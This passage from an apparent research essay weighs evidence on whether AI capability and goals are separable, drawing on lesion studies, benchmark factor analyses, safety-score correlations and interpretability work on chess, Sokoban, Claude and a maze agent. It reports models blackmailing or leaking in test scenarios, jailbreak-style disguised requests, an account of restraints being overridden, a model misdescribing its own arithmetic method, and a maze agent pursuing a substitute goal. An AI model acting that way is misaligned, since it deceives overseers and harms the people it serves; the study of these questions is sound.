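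Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reproduced part of this problem in the laboratory with a card game, described in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994). The player starts with $2,000 in play money and repeatedly draws a card from one of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, and the player has to find out which decks are worth choosing.

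| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250, in several penalties | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, in one penalty | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, in several penalties | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, in one penalty | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage, including EVR, kept going back to A and B. In a follow-up, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues reported that three of six patients could say which decks were bad but still chose from them. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a risky deck, and the patients did not. Damasio proposes that feelings from past outcomes mark options as good or bad before a person has reasoned about them, and that without them a person has too many options to compare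 and no way to stop deliberating.

### What critics found in the gambling task

Later work weakened this explanation. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned healthy players in more detail as they played. Players who chose well could usually already say which decks were better, so their choices did not require an unconscious signal that came before this knowledge.

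In *Different underlying impairments in decision-making following ventromedial and dorsolateral frontal lobe damage in humans*, Fellows and Farah (2005) identify a problem with the order of the cards. The first penalty in deck B comes at the ninth card, so a player can collect $800 from it before losing anything. Players therefore learn to prefer a bad deck and must reverse that preference to do well. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that penalties appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty with the original task may therefore have been in changing a learned preference rather than in caring about the future.

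Healthy people do not reliably pass the test either. *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever et al., 2013) compared several sets of results and found that many healthy players preferred decks with infrequent losses, including deck B. A poor score alone is therefore weak evidence that someone has lost the ability to judge long-term consequences.

Intelligence may survive frontal lobe damage less well than conventional tests suggest. Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested patients with frontal damage who had scored high on a conventional intelligence test. They did much worse on a test of solving unfamiliar problems. Conventional tests rely partly on knowledge acquired before the injury, so they can miss a loss of reasoning ability.

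The contrast between EVR's test results and his life is still evidence for some kind of separability. He could describe a sensible course of action and fail to take it. An AI like this could have an excellent understanding of human values that had little influence on what it did.

But EVR lost a great deal of capability, judged by what he could bring about. He could not settle on a restaurant, whereas someone whose goals alone had changed would still pursue the new ones effectively. An intelligence test sets the goal and makes clear when the task is over. In ordinary life, people have to judge which options deserve attention and when to stop comparing them, so valuing things is part of being competent.

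EVR's case does not fit the simplest bundle either. If each skill came with its own separate tendencies, we would expect an injury to impair some areas of life and spare others. EVR had trouble with decisions about business, marriage and dinner, which suggests that they depend on shared machinery. The brain may have a general system for making choices that is closely entangled with motivation, rather than a neutral planner with a goal attached. This inference rests on very few patients, whose injuries were large and irregular. They were also adults who had already developed their abilities, so their cases cannot show whether the same abilities could have developed with different goals, as premise 1 claims.

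### One species and a different learning process

All humans share one evolutionary history, so billions of people count as only one trial of whether a search process finds general intelligence. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, which Cannell acknowledges, because only a species that survived becoming intelligent could be discussing the question. One trial can refute a universal claim, such as the claim that a search process always produces minds that want what it selected for, but it cannot show how often such a process would find a general capability core or how often the resulting goals would differ from what it selected for.

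Human evolution also differs from AI training because selection changes genes, which only set up the brain's learning, while gradient descent adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. No ancestral human had a concept of genetic fitness for selection to attach a desire to, but a language model acquires concepts such as honesty from its training text. Developers therefore have a chance to connect a model's conduct to the concept they care about. The brain also has specialized circuits that signal reward to the regions that learn from it. An ordinary language model has no such division when it runs, so even if goals and abilities were cleanly separated in people, that would not show that they are separate in a trained network.

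## Test scores: whether abilities share a common source

Human evolution is a single trial, but developers have trained hundreds of AI models, and researchers have given many of them the same tests. If training tends to produce a general capability core, models that do well on one kind of test should do well on others. They do, but several other explanations predict the same pattern.

The statistics are easier to follow in a small example. Suppose that many students take four tests, and that their scores have the correlations below. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together exactly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together.)

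| | Arithmetic | Algebra | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algebra | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Vocabulary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis summarizes such a table. Variance measures how widely scores spread, and the analyst first rescales the four tests so that each has a variance of 1, for a total of 4. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most among the students, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.5 on every test, and the sum has a variance of 2.8, so one number per student accounts for 70% of the total variance. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.5 on the mathematics tests and −0.5 on the language tests, so it separates students who are better at mathematics from those who are better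 at language. It accounts for 20% of the variance, and two smaller components account for the remaining 10%.

Factor analysis, a related method, tries to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each, including luck. Both methods describe differences between test-takers. If every student had the same reasoning ability, that ability would add nothing to the 70%, however heavily they relied on it. The size of the general factor therefore does not measure how much of anyone's performance comes from a common source.

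Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he attributed this to a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. He distinguishes psychometric *g*, which is this component and summarizes the scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity in the mind that causes the scores to correlate. Premise 1 of the sharp left turn argument, that general capability has a simple core, needs something like psychological *g*.

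### How many abilities can look like one

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that needs no general ability. In his model, the mind has many small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a sample of them.

The smallest case has three abilities, A, B and C. One test uses A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C. Any two tests share one of their two abilities, so if the abilities vary equally, every correlation is 0.5. The first component then accounts for (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 67%, of the variance, although no ability is common to all three tests.

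A larger example looks more like real data. Suppose there are 100 abilities, and each test adds up a person's levels on a random 60 of them. Two tests share 36 abilities on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for about (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64%, of the variance. A given ability has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of contributing to all ten tests, so on average fewer than one of the 100 abilities contributes to all of them.

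The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, reading helps a child learn history, and knowing some history helps the child understand more books. In a version with two abilities, each settles at the limit it would reach alone plus a fraction *m* of the other's final level. If these limits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the abilities is 2*m*/(1 + *m*²). With *m* = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, although neither ability is general.

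Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, comes closer to describing a core. Each test needs several processes. Some are specific to words or shapes, and others, such as controlling attention, are needed for many kinds of test. The general processes act as bottlenecks, so someone who can't keep the conditions of a puzzle in mind will fail it, however good they are with words or shapes. But there are several of these general processes, and none of them is a planner that works out how to reach a goal. As Krakauer notes, all three theories allow for psychometric *g* in a limited form and rule out psychological *g*.

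Thomson's model is close to the rival picture of an entangled bundle, except that the abilities in his model don't come with tendencies to act in particular ways. The model also shows how a bundle could handle a new domain. A new task draws on another sample of the same abilities, so a system that has most of them will probably do well.

### Factor studies of AI models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three accounted for 82% of the variance. The factors overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, but models trained to follow instructions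 tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, though a second method gave similar factors.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on eight benchmarks (standard tests). The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because Burnell and colleagues used a method that spreads shared variance over several correlated factors, whereas principal component analysis puts as much variance as possible into the first component.

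Studies of newer models also find one large component. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, analysed the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer's figure is 90%, for 19 models and five benchmarks.

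These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on which models and tests the analyst includes. A sample ranging from very weak to very strong models will usually have a larger first component than a sample of models with similar ability.

### What size, data and time could explain

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

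Test scores can look as though they reflect one general ability even when the underlying skills are separate. Suppose that five skills have nothing in common and each needs its own training data, but developers with larger budgets buy more data of every kind. If the budget accounts for 70% of the variance in each skill and the rest is independent, any two skills have a correlation of 0.7. The first principal component then accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.7)/5, or 76%, of the total variance.

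Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared and the new model fitted the data better for its complexity.

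Release dates have a similar effect. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the correlation between capability and release date is 0.88 across 757 models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new models makes benchmarks agree more. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by predicting each score from the release date and analysing only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so steady improvement over time explains only a small part of it. But models from the same month can still differ greatly in size and training data, and the remaining 77% could reflect those differences.

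Training text is another possible common cause. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages. A developer who chooses better pages may get a model that answers more law and chemistry questions correctly, even if it stores the two subjects separately. Developers also train with popular benchmarks in mind.

None of this rules out a general core, because larger networks might score better on everything by containing a better general reasoner. Both explanations predict the correlations, so the correlations give little reason to prefer either. A more useful experiment would train a model on one skill alone and measure whether unrelated skills improve. Epoch AI suggests the less direct check of finding an unusual test that developers have not trained for and seeing whether scores on it track the general component. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained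 on, so they do not know which tests are unusual.

### Uneven performance

A large general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. If three models score 90, 92 and 94 on a law exam, and 5, 10 and 15 on a test of counting objects in pictures, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though every model is good at law and terrible at counting. Rescaling the scores removes this difference between the tests. So a model that solves a hard problem and fails an easy one is evidence against a core that works equally well everywhere, but not against a single factor.

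Evidence against a single factor has to come from models that are good at different things. Epoch AI found a small second component with positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on getting its models to write software with little supervision, and they did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the component was borderline significant.

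The kind of task also makes a modest difference to how well tests agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. (A rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the models.)

Krakauer went further and argued that the general factor is starting to break up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. The 64% is weak evidence of anything, because four models can't differ in more than three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Models from the same period also tend to have more similar budgets than models from different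 periods, which lowers correlations whether or not there is a core.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this is a mathematical effect of removing the component. When five tests have nearly equal weights, what is left of each model's scores has to add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. However, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (+0.59), and school arithmetic problems with short programming tasks (+0.53). These exceptions are some evidence of narrower abilities beneath the general component, though from only 19 models.

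Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, compared 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that different models get different questions right. They calculated how much one could gain by always picking the best model for each question and the best of its attempts. Some of this gain would exist even if all the models were identical, since two copies of a model that each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will produce at least one right answer 75% of the time. Fowler and colleagues attribute part of the gain to specialization, which a single ability score cannot capture.

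A study with many more benchmarks found that some familiar distinctions between abilities are almost no help in predicting which questions a model gets right. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. For pairs of benchmarks, they hid some of the answers and tried to predict which ones each model had got right, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average for a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test, slightly less than for two reasoning tests. Summarization was easier to tell apart from the other capabilities.

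This fits a core that handles both knowledge and reasoning. It fits Thomson's model equally well, because tests labeled "knowledge" and tests labeled "reasoning" might draw on mostly the same small abilities.

### Which safety scores follow capability

If capability and alignment diverge as the sharp left turn argument predicts, one might look for early signs in safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these tests measure anything other than capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The paper scores the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of their results on 12 capability benchmarks, which accounted for 71% of the variance among the models. It then correlates these scores with the models' results on safety tests.

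Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that these alignment measures are very similar to capability benchmarks.

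That is a good criticism of the measures, but it does not show that alignment rises with capability. People prefer correct and useful answers, so a more capable model gets more votes regardless of what it would do given a chance to avoid shutdown.

Desai and colleagues found similar problems in newer data. Several benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks that had the same safety label. One is BBQ, a common test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

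Some of the correlations are negative. In another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, the model predicts from a description whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and it loses marks if its predictions differ by race or gender. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore score worse.

Refusal is largely separate from capability. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, but Desai and colleagues needed separate scores to predict the two kinds of refusal. Using separate scores improved prediction by 0.062, the largest improvement for any pairing of concepts. One test of excessive refusal was far more closely related to other such tests than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Refusal looks like a tendency that developers can increase or decrease at a given level of ability. However, tests graded by a language model resembled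 each other more than tests of the same concept did, so part of the separation may come from how researchers grade the answers.

### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

The surgical patient EVR could describe sensible conduct but failed to follow it. A safety score can likewise measure what a model knows without measuring how it behaves. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of score on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They later repeated two of the comparisons with about 40 models.

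| What the model has to do | Rank correlation with capability | With about 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| Tell safe from unsafe records of an AI agent's actions | +0.71 (MMLU), +0.49 (GPQA) | not repeated |
| Complete customer-service tasks | +0.60 | not repeated |
| Avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refuse forbidden requests disguised to get past its training | +0.08 | +0.34 |

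Judging the records was closely related to general knowledge, but conduct was not consistently related to it. These results don't settle premise 4, which says that capable systems override restraints. The negative figure for blackmail and leaks means that models with more knowledge behaved worse, but the relation was absent in the 19 models that Wang and colleagues added later (+0.07), and the combined estimate is uncertain. The knowledge tests may also miss the planning skills that premise 4 concerns.

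An incompetent model can look well behaved on measures of conduct. AgentHarm, for example, tests models on harmful tasks that take several steps, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest, and it had one of the lowest scores on science questions. It may have refused the harmful tasks, or tried them and failed.

After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with refusal of disguised requests. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that this willingness is a fairly stable trait and that general knowledge does not determine it. AgentHarm scores had little relation to blackmail and leaks (+0.13), so the trait does not extend to every kind of bad conduct.

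These results weaken the optimistic view that models will behave well simply because they become better at recognizing good behaviour. Soares expected such results when he warned that high scores on moral questions would be poor evidence about the sharp left turn. But the results do not show that models behave worse as they become more capable.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on who had built them. This suggests that something besides general ability, probably including the developers' training choices, has a large effect on behavior. The finding is compatible with premise 1, which requires that training could produce much the same abilities with different goals. It is also compatible with a bundle of skills to which developers have attached different habits. In either case, the scores do not show whether a model's restraints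 would hold in unfamiliar work.

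## Interpretability: what has been found inside trained networks

Two models can get the same test scores even if one contains a general planner and the other a large collection of separate skills. Researchers can try to tell them apart by examining their activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information, such as a future chess move, from a network's activations. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to see whether the output changes. Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations to change the network's behaviour in a particular way.

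A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. The theorem on world models has the same limitation. Patching and steering can show whether the network uses the information, because they change the activations and measure the effect.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Strong chess programs usually combine a neural network, which suggests moves, with separate search code, which examines their consequences. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the program Leela Chess Zero without the search code. This 109-million-parameter network still plays very well, although it processes each position only once. It might choose good moves by recognizing patterns on the current board or by working out later moves within that single pass.

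In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, white gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and white's rook checkmates on h4. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into the run on the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) divided the odds of the correct first move by about 6.6 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 other squares would lower it only to about 37%.

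A probe also predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights. One component of the network often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in that component to zero cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

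This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce look-ahead, but it does not show how often Leela relies on it. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, which left 22,500 out of 900,000. They also followed a single line of play, whereas search usually compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs that the network considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, but also found that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

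Look-ahead can also lose to habit. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and has no effect on the final move. The subtitle gives the answer: "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". (A prior here is a learned expectation about which moves are usually good.)

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction.

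Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its routes became more accurate.

They then used the probes for steering. A probe detects a prediction such as "the agent will never step here" by comparing a square's activations, *g*, with a learned pattern, *w*. Adding the pattern to the activations,

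*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

should therefore make the agent plan as though the prediction were true. In levels with a short route and a long one, Bush and colleagues added the "never" pattern along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Patterns from random probes succeeded in 4% to 34%.

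The Sokoban agent therefore makes plans and acts on them. But the edits changed its route while its goal stayed the same, since an edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. An agent that searches backward from the targets has its goal built into the way it plans. The experiments don't show whether the same planning process could be used for a different goal, such as pushing every box into a corner. Bush and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

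### Planning and reasoning in a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", each of which is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. They traced how the features affected each other, then tested the results by suppressing or activating the same features in the original model.

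In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

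The model can also chain facts together. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones makes it answer "Sacramento". A shortcut linking Dallas directly to Austin also contributes, so the answer comes partly from reasoning and partly from memory.

Some of this machinery works across languages. When the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, many of the same features are active. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength. The strong reading of Premise 2 requires shared parts like these.

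Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. They also looked for planning in poems, but planning one line of verse is much simpler than planning a project. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan.

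### A workspace that many processes can read

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work in parallel, and a small shared workspace that makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something with a similar function in newer Claude models. (Whether this has any bearing on consciousness is a separate question, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss.)

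For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. It averages the effect over a thousand texts, so the direction captures a readiness to say the word in general, not just in one context. To swap two concepts, the method measures how much of each direction is present and exchanges the amounts. For example, if the activations contain five units of "spider" and none of "ant", the edited activations contain five of "ant" and none of "spider", and everything else stays the same.

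Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally outputs "eight" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After this swap, it outputs "six", although neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the question or the answer. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

One edit can also affect several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as one would expect if separate processes all read the same entry. Across countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

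Other processes bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The workspace accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. With the workspace suppressed, the model can still write fluently and draw many routine inferences, but it struggles with more complex reasoning.

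Of the studies of language models described here, this one comes closest to finding a general capability core. However, in the theory that inspired the comparison, a workspace connects many specialized processors and is not itself a planner. An entangled bundle could also have a workspace, which would make it more capable in new domains because skills the model learned separately could use each other's results.

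The workspace may carry restraints as well as facts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct then improved even when nobody interrupted, and concepts such as "honest" appeared in its workspace. Removing these concepts largely undid the improvement. A restraint in the workspace could therefore influence many tasks, which would help alignment generalize. But restraints that all depend on the workspace could also fail together, and they might not affect what the model does automatically.

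### Arithmetic, orbits and the case for a bundle

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that plans rhymes, adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other looks up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

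*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models in general solve arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics". For example, it classifies one neuron, which promotes the outputs "5", "05" and "005", as responding to results between 4 and 6. Many such neurons, each responding to its own pattern, could produce correct sums without any one of them performing the whole addition.

This looks like the bundle, but a narrow rule can have wide uses. The features that add 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also active when the model fills in the year of a journal citation. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. The small abilities in Thomson's model of test scores are also narrow but widely used.

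Small rules can also work in sequence. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the workspace method shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths in the network. The way a model adds two numbers in a single pass also doesn't show how it would handle a long problem, where it could write out the steps or run a program.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether accurate predictions come from a general understanding of the subject. Its method, the inductive bias probe, repeatedly fits a trained model to small artificial datasets and examines how the model fills in what the data leave open. A model that had absorbed Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should extrapolate in ways that obey Newton's laws. But a model that predicted orbits did not recover the law of gravitation,

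*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance between them, *r*. (*G* is a constant.)

This counts against the strong reading of premise 2. Training penalized every wrong prediction, as Yudkowsky says reality does, yet the model learned patterns that worked for orbits rather than a theory that would also apply to falling apples. However, a model that sees only orbits has little need for such a theory. According to the arguments for a core, general methods should appear when training tasks are varied, so a model trained on such a narrow task is a weak test of them.

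*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a broader hypothesis, which it calls "fractured entangled representation". Under this hypothesis, ordinary training tends to split knowledge that should be unified across several redundant parts of a network. These parts then become entangled with unrelated ones, so behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. If so, a correction in one domain might miss some copies of the faulty knowledge and might cause damage elsewhere.

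This hypothesis is about networks in general, but the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares across languages suggest that it does not apply equally to everything a network learns. It also concerns entanglement between pieces of knowledge, whereas the rival picture concerns entanglement between skills and goals. A network could have badly organized knowledge and still use it to pursue one goal.

### A maze agent with two goals

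Most of these experiments concern what a network knows or plans. A maze-solving network offers a more direct test of whether one can change a network's goal without harming its skill.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to that corner earned much the same reward, which is the kind of case premise 3 is about. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network still navigates well but sometimes heads for the corner instead of the cheese.

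Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide at a fork. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances were right 82% of the time. The network was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line.

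The straight-line distance should not matter to an efficient planner, because the agent cannot walk through walls. Yet it helped to predict the outcome even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. This suggests that seeing the cheese nearby makes the network more likely to pursue it. Shard theory would predict this. (Alex Turner, one of its developers, supervised the study.)

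Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values mark where the cheese is. When they replaced the 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the preferred move changed in only 11%.

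They could also redirect the agent by hand. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in one channel, to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. But some places were hard to reach this way, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability, per step, that the agent would move directly towards the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would take ten steps without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time, though it could still reach the square after a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

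Mini and colleagues also edited the network's activations using steering vectors. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference in activations as a "cheese vector". They made a "corner vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose paths reached further into the top-right corner. They then added or subtracted these vectors as the network ran.

| Edit | Effect on the agent's choice at the fork |
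|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go towards the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to go towards the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to go towards the corner |

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. However, reversing the sign of either vector does not reverse its effect.

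It is also unclear whether the cheese edits change what the network pursues or only where it registers the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. Similarly, moving a restaurant on a navigation device's map changes where the driver ends up but not the destination they entered. The corner vector is a better candidate for a goal because it often works in other mazes, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner.

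The network's skill and goals are therefore partly separable in operation. After the edits, the agent can still find its way through a maze to a new place. But the edits cannot send it to an arbitrary destination, because it is still drawn to the corner, other circuits still track the real cheese, and the layout of the maze affects which goal prevails. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable.

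They also studied networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in larger or smaller areas. Two networks trained with cheese only in the top-right corner square, or in the 2 × 2 block there, did not pursue it outside the top-right 5 × 5 block. Networks trained on larger areas did, but even the one trained with cheese throughout a 15 × 15 block was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner. More varied training strengthened the intended goal of reaching the cheese, as defenders of wrapper-minds would expect, but did not remove the substitute goal of reaching the corner.

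### From small networks to current models

The results from games show what training can produce, and this should hold for larger networks, but they do not show what training usually produces. Chess and Sokoban reward looking ahead far more consistently than most text that language models learn from, and Jenner and colleagues say that their findings do not allow immediate conclusions about language models. The maze network has only 3.5 million parameters and was trained only to find cheese.

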